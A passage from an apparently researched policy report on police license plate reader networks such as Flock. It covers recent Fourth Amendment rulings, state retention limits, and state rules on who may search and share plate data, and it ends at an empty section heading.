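Hill's opinion prompted a defendant in Alabama, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, to ask the court to suppress evidence from a plate database. Judge Bill Lewis refused in November. Sanders (2026) reports in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that Lewis relied on *Knotts* and described the database as a source of snapshots rather than a 24-hour surveillance system. Lewis wrote that the system collects data only when a car passes a camera, and that even then it collects and keeps little.

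Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. She had warned that plate readers might spread until they resembled a fleet of drones over a city, and he answered that a court must rule on the facts as they are. His objection to the drone comparison is fair, but it does not refute her ruling, because the fifty sightings of Kyle's car were not speculative and "snapshot" does not describe a month of sightings well.

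The California case, *SIREN v. San Jose*, is a civil suit by an immigrant rights network and the state branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, both nonprofits that serve San Jose residents. They argued that warrantless searches of the city's plate records violate the California Constitution, so *Chatrie* could guide the court but not bind it. The city has 474 Flock cameras and at first kept each read for a year. According to EFF's *Verified Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2025), audit documents showed 261,711 searches by San Jose police.

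The city filed a demurrer, a request to dismiss a case because the complaint would not justify a remedy even if its facts were true. In a tentative ruling in August, the judge compared plate readers to simple surveillance cameras. EFF lawyer Saira Hussain told the local television station KTVU that phone location records and aerial surveillance were closer comparisons (*Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit*). The court dismissed the suit in October. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, object that the court ignored the Supreme Court's decisions on collecting data about one person over time.

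The comparison with ordinary cameras is weak for historical searches. An officer can look through a security camera's footage for a particular car, but can't type in its plate number and get a year of its appearances at hundreds of cameras, as a plate reader system allows. In Norfolk, the city won only after experts had examined what its system recorded, a stage the San Jose plaintiffs never reached.

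### Why did Kyle win when the Norfolk drivers lost?

Fifty sightings in a month is about 1.7 a day. Norfolk's cameras fully matched each plaintiff's plate two to three times a day, yet those drivers lost and Kyle won, so the number of reads alone does not explain the results.

| Case | Ruling after *Chatrie*? | Did police search the person's plate records? | Were police investigating a known crime? | Result |
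|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (*Sturdivant*) | No | Yes | Yes | For the police |
| Norfolk (*Schmidt*) | No | No | No | For the city |
| Oklahoma (*Kyle*) | Yes | Yes | No | For the driver |
| Alabama | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the police |

One difference is that a deputy looked Kyle up, whereas Davis had to rely on a hypothetical query. An actual query makes the intrusion easier to see, but it cannot explain the result alone, because police had also run queries in Cleveland and Alabama, and those defendants lost.

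Geography explains only part of the difference between the two cases. Kyle's sightings came from several states, while Norfolk's cameras cover one city. A search of Norfolk's full database would have returned roughly as many reads of each plaintiff's car as Alaniz found of Kyle's, all of them close to home. Those reads would probably reveal more about where someone works, shops or worships than fifty reads spread across several states. The wider network shows long-distance travel, which is what interested the deputy, and a driver cannot escape its cameras by leaving town.

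Davis ruled five months before *Chatrie*, while Hill based much of her reasoning on it. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Smalley that Hill's ruling in *Kyle* was a direct result of the Supreme Court's decision. He may be right, but *Chatrie* did not compel her ruling, since Lewis and the San Jose court later reached the opposite result.

*Kyle* also differs from the other criminal cases because the deputy had no reason for suspicion. In those cases, police were looking for a robber, a thief or some other suspect, while Alaniz had only a car from California to go on. Legally, this should not affect whether the query was a search, which a court must decide before it asks whether police had good grounds for it. But judges notice such facts, and Hill's complaint that police could use the records for any purpose fits a deputy who had no crime to investigate.

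The best explanation is probably that the query was made without suspicion, there was a new Supreme Court decision, and Judge Lewis read that decision broadly. Lewis disagreed with Hill about the law rather than treating the Alabama case as a milder version of *Kyle*, so he might well have ruled against Kyle too.

### A warrant for every historical search

Judges and advocates have drawn three rules from these cases. EFF and the ACLU of Northern California, which represent the San Jose plaintiffs, want the strictest. Their suit, according to CAIR, sought an order requiring police to get a warrant before searching the city's plate database. Robert Frommer, who directs the Institute for Justice's Fourth Amendment project, told Smalley that the factors in *Chatrie* fit plate readers "to a T".

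*Chatrie* supports this rule because the Court refused to exempt short extracts from a large database and insisted that police must know whether they are conducting a search before they see the results. An officer typing in a plate does not know whether the system will return two reads or two hundred. A rule covering every query is also easy to follow, and it would have stopped Alaniz, who had no facts to show a judge.

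The main objection to the rule is that many queries reveal almost nothing. One photograph of a car leaving a robbery is much like one from a shop's security camera, and *Carpenter* did not restrict such cameras. The rule would also be awkward to apply when police do not have a plate number. In the Virginia lottery-ticket case, a warrant would have had to cover every similar BMW that passed the cameras, much as a geofence warrant covers every phone in an area. The Supreme Court has not said whether geofence warrants are valid.

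Police who have a named suspect and a plate could often get a warrant easily. Judge Calabrese thought the Cleveland investigators probably had enough evidence for one. Police could still search without a warrant in an emergency, such as a kidnapping. But they could not seek warrants for anything like 261,711 searches, so they would have to run far fewer. They would also lose the quick checks they now make early in an investigation, when they have only a tip.

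### A warrant only for long searches

Hill's opinion fits a narrower rule, since she objected to tracking over an extended period and left room for some searches without a warrant. Under that rule, police could look for a car near a crime scene on the night of the crime but would need a warrant to retrieve a month of its travels. The rule follows the concurring opinions in *Jones* and matches what plate data can reveal, since a routine shows up only over many days.

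But the Supreme Court rejected a very similar rule in *Chatrie*. Kagan's question about the morning and the afternoon applies just as well to an officer who runs four one-week searches instead of one monthly search, or to two agencies that each run their own. Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that length affects what a plate search reveals much more than what a phone search reveals. Two hours of phone data contains about 60 location points, while two hours of plate data often contains none. The Court was not considering such sparse data when it refused to set a time limit.

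Police would need a more precise limit than "an extended period." A cautious department could use the seven-day limit from *Carpenter*, which Alito still accepted for phone records. It would then have to cap the date range of ordinary queries and count repeated searches for the same plate toward the same limit. An agency on Flock's seven-day default could rarely search its own cameras' records over a longer period.

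### No warrant while cameras are sparse

Davis, Lewis and Flock all argue that today's networks record too little to require a warrant. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025) describes the company's reads as separate still images taken at fixed places, not an always-on dossier. Most courts that have considered plate searches agree, and *Chatrie* leaves room for that view because Kagan contrasted a near-complete record of a phone's movements with a car in plain view on the road. The position also keeps judges' decisions based on evidence about real systems.

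The Institute for Justice (2025) replied to it before *Chatrie*, in its brief for the Norfolk plaintiffs. The brief argued that surveillance can invade privacy without capturing all of a person's movements, and that gaps between cameras do not matter if police can infer habits from what the cameras do record. The second claim goes too far, since large gaps make many inferences impossible. A more serious difficulty is deciding which cameras to count, since a city may have few of its own but let its officers search a much denser shared network.

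Under this position, the Fourth Amendment currently requires nothing of police, though state laws and department policies still apply. Police are still at legal risk as networks grow, because no court has said how dense a network can be before the Fourth Amendment limits its use.

In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) argued in November that recent federal and state cases indicate that plate readers are unconstitutional. Lewis's ruling two weeks later shows that the law is still unsettled. *Chatrie* has made the argument for requiring warrants credible in federal court, but the ruling relies on a kind of record that most plate networks still don't produce. Requiring a warrant for long searches fits the facts of plate data best, but of the possible rules it is the hardest to reconcile with Kagan's refusal to set a time limit.

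### The appeals to come

The Norfolk drivers' appeal was still pending before the Fourth Circuit in October. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, had filed a brief supporting them in April, ten weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* (EPIC, 2026). The appeal gives the judges unusually good evidence of how often a city's cameras record individual drivers. The result is hard to predict because the Fourth Circuit ruled against Baltimore's surveillance planes in 2021, but its judges split 7–7 in 2025 on whether the police had conducted a search in *Chatrie*.

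Elijah Porter asked the Supreme Court in July to review the Fifth Circuit's decision against him. Because his case depended on an alert, it is poorly suited to resolving the question of historical searches.

*Kyle* would suit that purpose better. Oklahoma authorities had not said by October 7 whether they would appeal, but Flock expects them to. It says several other recent decisions in Oklahoma reached the opposite result. An appeal would go to the Tenth Circuit, whose ruling, unlike Hill's, would bind federal courts in Oklahoma and five other states.

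EFF has said it will appeal the San Jose dismissal. Three residents also filed a federal class action over the same cameras in April 2026, with the Institute for Justice among their lawyers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose*. They are suing on behalf of every San Jose driver whose vehicle the cameras had photographed in the previous year.

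## How long may plate records be kept, and what does deleting them cost police?

American police may keep ordinary plate reads for three minutes in New Hampshire, 21 days in Virginia and up to five years in Alabama. About twenty states have no statute on plate readers, so the police department and its contract with the supplier usually determine how long reads are kept. Unlike a warrant rule, a retention limit applies before anyone searches, so even an officer with a good reason cannot look up a deleted read. It is harder to establish what police lose as a result, because court cases show that investigators sometimes rely on reads several weeks old, but not how often they need them.

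### Three minutes to five years

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 28 states with plate reader statutes in September 2026, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*. The conference had counted 16 in February 2022, according to the State of Oregon. Washington, Oregon, Connecticut, New Mexico, Kentucky and New Jersey joined the list in 2026.

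The total depends on what counts as a plate reader law. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems* (2025), a survey of state laws, includes New York, Oklahoma and Rhode Island, which the conference leaves out. Oklahoma's law covers only a program against uninsured drivers, and Rhode Island's covers only toll collection. The conference's 28 also include some narrow laws, such as Indiana's, which concerns homeowners' associations, and Kansas's, which only exempts plate data from open-records requests.

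The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association found that seven of the 25 jurisdictions with plate reader rules, including Florida, Illinois and Maryland, set no limit on how long records may be kept. California limits how long its Highway Patrol may keep the data, but other agencies in the state need only publish a policy that says how long they keep it. San Jose, for example, initially chose one year.

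| Place | Ordinary retention limit |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes |
| Connecticut, Maine, Virginia, Washington | 21 days |
| California Highway Patrol | 60 days |
| North Carolina | 90 days |
| Arkansas | 150 days, or 60 for private landowners and businesses |
| Utah | 9 months |
| Vermont | 18 months |
| Colorado | 3 years |
| Alabama | 5 years |
| Texas, Ohio, Pennsylvania and others | No plate reader statute |

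The figures for Maine, Utah and Vermont come from an older Pew article, and legislatures may have changed them since. North Carolina's figure comes from EFF's list of state laws. Colorado's rule applies to government surveillance footage in general, and Alabama's limit is in an administrative rule rather than a statute.

New Hampshire's limit leaves police almost no plate records to search. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, police may not record or transmit reads and must destroy them within three minutes. They may keep a read that led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or that identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast. They can also enter a partial plate from a serious crime and wait for a reader to find a match, but they can't look up where the car was an hour earlier. The law was due to expire on January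 1, 2027, but legislators cancelled the expiry in May with the New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026).

Virginia adopted a 21-day limit on keeping plate records after years of bargaining. In 2015 Governor Terry McAuliffe called a proposed seven-day limit a risk to public safety, and the legislature rejected a 60-day limit. In 2025 legislators sent Governor Glenn Youngkin a bill with the 21-day limit, and he asked them to raise it to 30, according to Land Line, a truckers' magazine. The House refused by 47 votes to 46.

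A year later, Washington's legislators also chose 21 days. Critics there consider that too long, according to *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026), an account of the law by the campaign site Ban the Cams. In New York, civil liberties groups want a 48-hour limit, Campbell (2026) reported in November in *NY civil liberties groups push for 48-hour limit*.

### What a week or a year of reads can show

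The table below shows how many reads of a car's plate a single search would recover under different retention limits, assuming 2.5 reads a day, about the rate at which Norfolk's cameras matched the plaintiffs' plates. It also estimates how easily an analyst could spot a weekly habit, such as Friday prayers. An analyst needs to see the trip at least twice to suspect a habit, and the estimate assumes that a camera catches the car on half of the weekly trips.

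| Retention period | Reads recovered | Weekly trips in the period | Chance of seeing the trip at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | About 17 | 1 | None |
| 21 days | About 52 | 3 | 50 percent |
| 30 days | 75 | 4 | 69 percent |
| 1 year | About 900 | 52 | Nearly certain |

Cutting retention from 30 days to 21, as Norfolk did, hides little. Cutting it to seven days hides more, because no weekly trip can appear twice. Even a week of reads can reveal a commute, because most people make that trip five times. Three or four weeks may also reveal a shift pattern that alternates from week to week. A year would show monthly medical appointments, and probably when the driver moved house or changed jobs.

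Most drivers in Norfolk would leave fewer plate reads than the plaintiffs did, though they would leave more in a denser network. A short retention period also does not protect a single sensitive trip made yesterday, and Justice Kagan treated such trips as private in *Chatrie*.

### Reads that outlive the limit

All 18 jurisdictions with a limit allow some reads to be kept longer, usually because they relate to a criminal investigation. Under the Code of Virginia, a department must keep reads that are part of an ongoing investigation, prosecution or civil action. It may have to wait years to delete them, until the investigation ends without charges or the courts have finished with the case, including any appeals.

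The statute does not specify how many reads can become part of one investigation. A detective might save one photograph of a suspect's car or everything the cameras near a crime scene recorded. Flock's reported traffic works out to about 230 reads per camera per hour. At that rate, ten cameras would record about 4,600 reads in two hours, nearly all involving people with no connection to the crime.

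Connecticut, whose limit took effect on October 1, 2026, has stricter rules for criminal evidence. A supervising officer must approve keeping reads past the limit, and the department must record the purpose and any case number, according to the legislature's research office in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026). If the case ends in a prison sentence, the department must delete the reads when the last person convicted leaves prison.

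The same law has a much looser exception, under which agencies may keep reads that could help prove that a future offence is a repeat one carrying a higher penalty. Legislators may have had parking and traffic violations in mind, but the exception also covers criminal offences, and Chen mentions no time limit for it. Nobody can know who will reoffend, so an agency that read the exception broadly could justify keeping almost any read.

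The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia noted that Norfolk's 21-day retention period does not prevent police from keeping downloaded plate reads for much longer. Virginia's statute, however, forbids downloads unrelated to a permitted purpose. Its deletion rule also covers "all forms of data collected or generated" by the system, which seems to include an officer's copy, although someone in the department still has to find and delete that copy.

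Other agencies may hold copies too. In Alabama, a department must send the plate, time and place of each read to a state registry within 48 hours, and the registry keeps them for five years. An Alabama town could delete its own reads after a week, and police could still search the state's copy. Virginia mostly avoids this because an agency that receives reads from a Virginia department must follow the same rules. Connecticut's 21-day limit applies to any reads an agency holds, however it acquired them.

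In a shared network, an agency can search another department's reads for as long as that department keeps them. The Oklahoma deputy who looked up Melisa Kyle's rental car got more than fifty sightings from several states. If every department involved had deleted its reads after seven days, he would have seen perhaps a dozen. A seven-day limit at his own sheriff's office alone would still have let him see most of the other agencies' sightings.

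Private cameras can also fall outside the time limits set for police. Virginia's law does not apply to systems that private owners use for purposes other than criminal justice, so a shopping centre that uses plate readers to manage parking may keep its reads for longer than the police can. Arkansas closes most of this gap by giving private landowners and businesses a shorter retention period than the police.

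A deleted read may survive in a backup. Virginia and New Hampshire both require that destroyed data be unrecoverable, which should rule out a backup that someone could restore, but outsiders have little means of checking. Before Virginia approves a system, the supplier must certify that the system can delete data this way, which does not prove that it deletes everything on time. In the Norfolk case, the plaintiffs disputed the city's account that all data disappears after the retention period, but they agreed that the point did not affect the outcome.

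Virginia departments keep their audit logs for two years, longer than the 21 days they may keep plate reads. By law, the log covers "all records of queries and responses". If a department takes "responses" to include the sightings a search returned, the log will preserve those locations long after the 21-day limit was supposed to remove them. Saving them would help a defendant show how thoroughly police had tracked a car, which nobody could establish in the Cleveland robbery case.

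### Flock recommends seven days

On August 13, 2026, Flock Safety announced that it would recommend keeping plate records for seven days instead of 30 (*Flock Safety Unveils New Privacy, Audit Controls for ALPR System*, 2026). The company was under commercial pressure. Since January, more than 50 agencies or communities had cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off their cameras, according to the campaign group DeFlock (Times Republican, *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network*, 2026).

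If every customer moved from 30 days to seven, the network would hold about three-quarters fewer reads at any time, so a thief who broke into it or an officer who misused it would find that much less. But Flock did not require anyone to change. Carscoops' *Flock’s Big Privacy Overhaul Comes Down To One Word* points out that existing customers keep their current settings unless they choose otherwise, and that new ones can set whatever period they like. They can still choose 30 days or longer, according to Tsui (2026), in *Flock Cameras Will Now Keep Your Car's Photos For 7 Days*.

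A new default mainly affects customers who have not yet chosen a setting. Flock already serves thousands of police agencies, so the change will have little effect at first unless many of them adopt it.

Flock also introduced "Evidence Mode", which lets a department keep data from an active investigation for longer. Carscoops asked whether the mode saves a single image or every result of a search, who must approve it, and whether the data is deleted when the case closes. Virginia's case exception is hard to assess because it leaves the same questions open. Civil liberties advocates told Times Republican that police had tried some of Flock's new safeguards before.

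Flock's recommendation is weak evidence that a week is enough for most police work. The company sells searches of past plate records, so it has little reason to recommend a period too short for those searches to be useful. But it was also losing customers over privacy, and may have accepted a less useful product to keep its remaining customers.

### What police lose

Police lose almost no hotlist alerts when plate records are deleted quickly, and New Hampshire allows these alerts under its three-minute limit on keeping records. Hit rates are therefore a poor measure of the value of stored reads. The rates in Sioux Falls and Los Angeles, both under 1 percent, show how many uninvolved drivers the cameras record, but not how many reads later helped solve a crime.

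Norfolk's police have used their plate-reader system to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles seen leaving violent crimes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Once police know the plate, they can rely largely on alerts to find stolen cars and missing people. To find a vehicle seen leaving a violent crime, police usually need stored reads, though these may be only hours or days old if a witness comes forward promptly.

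Police argue for longer retention periods mainly because some crimes come to light late. A family may wait before reporting an adult missing, and a victim of sexual assault may wait months to come forward. Detectives may not connect a string of burglaries until the fifth one, and will then want to know which car was near the first four. The photographs in the Cleveland robbery case spanned six weeks, so a 21-day limit would probably have deleted some before the analyst searched.

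A legislature that restricts access to old plate reads can still let police see them in a murder case, but no one can recover reads that have been deleted. Colorado lets officials consult its surveillance records after the first year only for listed reasons. Records that are kept can still be stolen, though, and a later legislature could loosen the restrictions.

Early deletion can also hurt defendants. A read that places a suspect's car across town may support an alibi, but the suspect may not learn of the accusation until weeks later, by which time the read may be gone. Minnesota, Nebraska and Utah let people accused of crimes ask that plate data be preserved, according to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association. In most places with a retention limit, only government agencies can ask.

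These are good reasons to keep some reads for a long time, but they do not always require keeping all of them. A year-long investigation does not need a one-year retention period if police save the relevant reads when someone reports the crime. The period has to cover the delay between the crime and the report, plus the time officers need to work out which cameras' reads to save. The hard cases are crimes that are reported late and crimes whose importance becomes clear only after a second offence.

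Keeping records longer also sometimes adds more repetition than new information. In the Massachusetts heroin case, the suspect's car had driven onto Cape Cod on 48 of 74 days. If those trips were evenly spread, a 21-day search would have shown about 14 of them and a seven-day search four or five. Police could have learned from either search that he went there often. The longer record made the pattern more convincing and showed how long it had lasted.

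This evidence does not show whether the limit should be seven, 21 or 30 days. The court cases arose because defendants objected to the searches, so they are not a fair sample of police work, and they rarely record how old the useful reads were when an officer found them. A study comparing crime in places with and without plate readers would not identify the right limit either, because it would combine the benefits of immediate alerts with those of old reads. There is a strong argument for keeping reads for a few days, since police often learn about a vehicle after it has left. The argument for keeping them for a year rests on a smaller group of serious crimes, and doing so requires storing far more data about everyone else.

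A better measure would be how old each read that helped an investigation was when an officer found it. Police could calculate this fairly easily, because reads are dated and audit logs record when each search took place. If 95 percent of useful reads were less than a week old, legislators could see that a seven-day limit would lose the other 5 percent, and which crimes those reads had helped investigate. Virginia requires departments to report each year how many searches they ran and for which kinds of offence, but not how old the useful reads were.

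## Who may search plate records, for what, and with whom may they be shared?

Until a plate read is deleted, rules limit the purposes for which police may search it, which agencies and officers may do so, and which outsiders may receive the results. Each limit blocks some uses that the others would allow. An officer who is authorised to search the records may not use them to look up an ex-wife's car, because that purpose is forbidden. A Virginia department may not let a Texas detective search its records, even for a murder investigation.

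Lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced plate reader bills in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted one, according to News From The States' *Despite widespread interest, only 3 states passed license plate reader laws* (2025). Virginia's law sets detailed limits on who may search plate records, for what purposes, and with whom the records may be shared.

### Virginia's rules, clause by clause

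Since July 1, 2025, the Code of Virginia has allowed police to use plate readers for three purposes. The first is to investigate a suspected crime under state law or a local ordinance. The second is to look for a missing or endangered person, or a human trafficking victim or suspect. The third is to receive hotlist alerts about those people, people with outstanding warrants, stolen vehicles and stolen plates.

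Under the crime clause, police may look up a driver they don't suspect, as long as they have reasonable suspicion that someone committed a crime. No judge or supervisor has to approve the search. But the clause does not extend to federal law or the laws of other states, so an officer can't lawfully search the records to enforce federal immigration law or a Texas abortion ban, although the statute doesn't mention immigration or abortion. A separate clause forbids police from using the system to interfere with lawful activities or to track people because of what they say.

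Any Virginia police department or sheriff's office may search plate records if it adopts a policy with training requirements. Before each search, the officer must enter the specific purpose, the type of offence and the related call or case number. On the rule's first day, after a Mercedes that had stalled sped away from Norfolk officers and struck one of them, their colleagues ran nearly 900 searches for its plate. WVTF's *Virginia police often search ALPR surveillance data for vague reasons* (2026) reports that their stated reasons included "assault on LEO", "inv" and "123". The statute clearly allowed searches for this investigation, but a reviewer who sees only "123" cannot tell whether an officer searched for police work or for personal reasons.

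A department may let other Virginia agencies search its reads for the same purposes. It may also give data to prosecutors, to defendants during a criminal case, to the supplier for maintenance, and to the public in an emergency or to find a missing or wanted person. It may not share data with any database belonging to another state, the federal government or a private company. Federal agents can still obtain reads with a court order or a court-issued subpoena. The administrative subpoenas that immigration officials often use would not be enough, because their own agency issues them.

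Anyone who wilfully misuses the system or unlawfully shares its data commits a Class 1 misdemeanor, Virginia's most serious class of misdemeanor. State prosecutors also can't use evidence that police obtained through deliberate misuse or unlawful sharing, though a defendant can. This rule protects drivers even where judges find no Fourth Amendment search, as in the Norfolk cases. But it binds only the state, so it doesn't help a person whom federal agents deport after an unlawful search of plate records. The statute gives drivers no right to sue.

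### California's short rule and long stalemate

California regulated sharing a decade earlier, with a 2015 law known as SB 34. An agency may not sell, share or transfer plate data "except to another public agency", and only as other law permits, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Agencies must also hold a public meeting before starting a program and publish a policy on how they use the data. The law lets each agency choose which purposes to permit.

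California's SB 34 defines a public agency as "the state, any city, county" and their subdivisions, as quoted in *ALPR Data Sharing and Access*, a policy of the state's prison department (CDCR). The law does not mention federal or out-of-state police. Attorney General Rob Bonta reads the definition as limited to California agencies and concludes that police may not share plate records with federal agencies, other states or private entities. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed this reading in its *Response to the Office of the Attorney General's Information Bulletin* (2024).

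Many departments shared the data anyway. Between June 2024 and September 2026, Bonta's office contacted 18 agencies about possible or known violations and sued the city of El Cajon, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). People harmed by a violation can also sue, but only if they find out about it.

California's legislators have tried to tighten the law every year since 2022 and failed each time. In 2025 they passed SB 274, which would have required regular data deletion and audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it would impede criminal investigations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom just vetoed a bill to regulate license plate readers* (2025). The 2026 bill, SB 1013, would have let police use the data only to find criminal suspects and missing people, and would have restricted sharing with national databases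 by default. Its sponsors replaced mandatory deletion with an archive that police could generally search only with a warrant. Nearly 40 police agencies and unions opposed the bill, some even after that concession. It passed the Senate, but the Assembly's majority leader, Cecilia Aguilar-Curry, stopped it before a vote, on the last day of the session.

### Illinois: two forbidden purposes

Illinois forbids particular uses instead of listing permitted ones. Since January 2024, the Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions* has barred owners and operators of plate readers from sharing data with a state or local jurisdiction that wants it to enforce a law interfering with reproductive or other lawful health care, or to detain or investigate people because of their immigration status. The rule covers private owners as well as police. An out-of-state police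 agency must declare in writing that it will respect both limits before it gets any data.

The wording leaves a large gap because "state or local" does not include federal agencies. Other Illinois laws limit how far local police may help with immigration enforcement, but this section does not stop a shopping centre from giving its plate reads to a federal agent.

It also contains no penalty. One Illinois police department, answering a public records request, wrote that outside agencies must affirm the limits to get access to Illinois networks. The department had never audited whether those agencies complied, according to MuckRock's *FOIA Request*. A bill summarized in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5231* would make wilful misuse a misdemeanor.

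### Oklahoma: does permission for one use forbid the rest?

Oklahoma's 2016 law authorises the use of plate readers to catch uninsured drivers. State Representative Tom Gann argues that police therefore may not use them for anything else. In September 2024 he found support in a McClain County case, *State v. Ifabiyi*.

A police sergeant in that case had stopped two people in a GMC Yukon and looked the car up in a federal plate database, which had recorded it heading south through Denton, Texas, on January 4, 2023. The sergeant calculated that the pair had spent less than three hours at their destination after a very long drive, and considered this typical of drug smugglers. According to the public radio station KGOU, the judge suppressed the plate evidence under state law but upheld the search of the car because the sergeant had also reported smelling marijuana. The ruling therefore hurt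 the prosecution much less than one would expect from Gann's warnings about endangered convictions.

The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024) adds that two bills to authorise wider use failed that year. That is some evidence that legislators thought police lacked permission, though they may have rejected the bills for other reasons. Flock told KGOU that its cameras collect no personal information about drivers, but that doesn't address what the insurance law permits. Police across the state have continued to use the cameras. One county judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an old, narrow law is a poor substitute for a legislature's decision on general police use.

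### The laws of 2026

Fear of federal immigration enforcement drove much of the legislation passed in 2026. OPB's *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (2026) reports that Senator Floyd Prozanski worried that police contracts would let federal agencies and other states use plate data for purposes unlawful in Oregon. The state's law sets authorised uses, requires audits and lets people sue private companies that improperly sell or use plate data, according to the American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Oregon Regulates Automatic License Plate Reader Data*.

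The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) is the most thorough plate reader law of the year. It passed 39 to 10 in the Senate and 84 to 10 in the House. Police may search for vehicles that are stolen, linked to a missing person, registered to someone wanted on a serious warrant, or involved in a felony or gross misdemeanor. They may not search to enforce immigration law, investigate protected health care or monitor constitutionally protected activity. The law also bans collecting plate data at clinics, schools, places of worship, courts, food banks and immigration facilities. Every agency must register its system with the attorney general.

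Washington also regulates the supplier directly. Sharing with unauthorised agencies must be off by default, and a supplier may not change sharing permissions through a software update without the agency's knowledge or consent. A supplier that breaks the law is liable under the state's consumer protection act. People who wilfully misuse the data commit a gross misdemeanor, and anyone injured can sue for damages. Washington's rule on evidence is weaker than Virginia's because it excludes information from knowing violations of the purpose rules but not from knowing violations of the separate sharing rules.

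Connecticut passed its plate reader law as part of a bill on immigration enforcement (LegiPlex, *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00397*, 2026). Reporters at CT Insider had found that agencies in other states had searched Connecticut's data thousands of times, giving reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration". According to Stop Flock's *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*, police may now share reads only with agencies in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island that offer the same terms, and the attorney general enforces the rules. No Republican voted for the bill, Police1 reported, and one opponent called the plate reader provisions "virtue signaling".

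| State | Purposes | Main outside recipients | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | State and local crimes, missing people, trafficking, listed alerts | Virginia police agencies | Misdemeanor, exclusion of evidence |
| California | Set by each agency | California public agencies | Attorney general, private suits |
| Illinois | No sharing to enforce abortion or immigration-status laws | Out-of-state police who sign a declaration | No penalty in the section |
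| Washington | Listed serious crimes, missing people, stolen vehicles, parking, traffic | Washington agencies | Misdemeanor, private suits, consumer law, exclusion of evidence |
| Connecticut | No sharing for immigration, reproductive or gender-affirming care investigations | Police in three nearby states | Attorney general |

In October, New York's legislature passed a bill that regulates private plate readers but exempts police networks, according to Crow's Nest's *New York passes license plate reader bill* (2026).

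### How outsiders reach a local database

Federal agencies can search a town's cameras directly if the settings allow it. HeraldNet's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection, among others, accessed several local networks in Washington State. The city of Everett then switched off a setting that had let any agency search its data. Auburn's police also turned off federal access after the Border Patrol used their system, according to *Auburn police turn off federal use of Flock camera system* (2025), a notice from the University of Washington's human rights centre (UWCHR). Direct access is the easiest route to close because changing one setting blocks every such search. But the town has to know that the setting is on, which is why Washington's rule on defaults matters.

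Changing that setting doesn't help when a local officer runs the search and passes on the result. Police around New York State have searched Flock's database on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to research by civil rights groups described in *New York police agencies are searching Flock data to aid immigration enforcement* (Quinlan, 2026). The system accepts these searches because the officer is an authorised user. Only a rule about the purpose of a search forbids them, and a violation shows up in the audit log only if the officer types the real reason. CT Insider could find the immigration searches because officers had labelled them plainly, but an officer who knows that "ICE" is forbidden can type "investigation" instead.

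Searches by police in other states also raise a problem of jurisdiction. In 2025, Texas police looking for a woman in an abortion-related case searched cameras across the country, including some in Mount Prospect, Illinois. Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias called this illegal, according to The Daily Illini's *Texas police illegally accessed Illinois license plate data* (2025). The Illinois statute places its duties on whoever operates the cameras or shares their data, not on the Texas officer who receives it. Illinois can discipline the Mount Prospect department much more easily than it can discipline a sheriff in Texas.

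Flock now plans to let customers choose which categories of offence other agencies may investigate with their cameras, and to block immigration searches entirely. It also promises to require case codes by the end of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026). The filter could stop honest officers from making prohibited searches by mistake. But it relies on the searcher to pick the right category, so it would be less effective against someone determined to evade it.

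### What police would lose

Police argue that plate records should be shared widely because drivers cross city and state lines, often within an hour of a crime. Plate readers have helped catch suspected murderers, bank robbers and hit-and-run drivers, as CalMatters' *‘Don’t Flock me’* (2026) acknowledges. The California State Sheriffs' Association argued that SB 1013 would have made the data less useful for solving crimes, finding missing people and clearing the innocent.

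Some of these benefits do not require sharing reads. When a car is stolen in Norfolk, police can put its plate on a national list, and a camera in North Carolina can raise an alert without anyone there searching Virginia's records. Virginia and Washington let their police compare reads with federal lists. A ban on sharing reads with other states mostly affects historical searches, such as learning where a murder suspect from North Carolina drove in Virginia last week. Under Virginia's law, an investigator from another state would need a court order or subpoena, or a Virginia agency with its own reason to investigate. That is a real drawback in urgent cases, but a much smaller one than losing every alert at the state line.

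Flock accepts many of these rules. Andrea Korb, its policy director, said in November that the company supports state legislation and independent audits but opposes requiring warrants, which she thinks would burden officers and make the system much less effective. Emily Grimmius of the Libertas Institute, a Utah policy group, replied that an audit finds abuse only afterwards, while a warrant could prevent it. Her argument is strongest for searches whose real purpose officers hide, because a judge would ask for facts and not just a one-word reason typed into a form.

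### Contracts and cancellations

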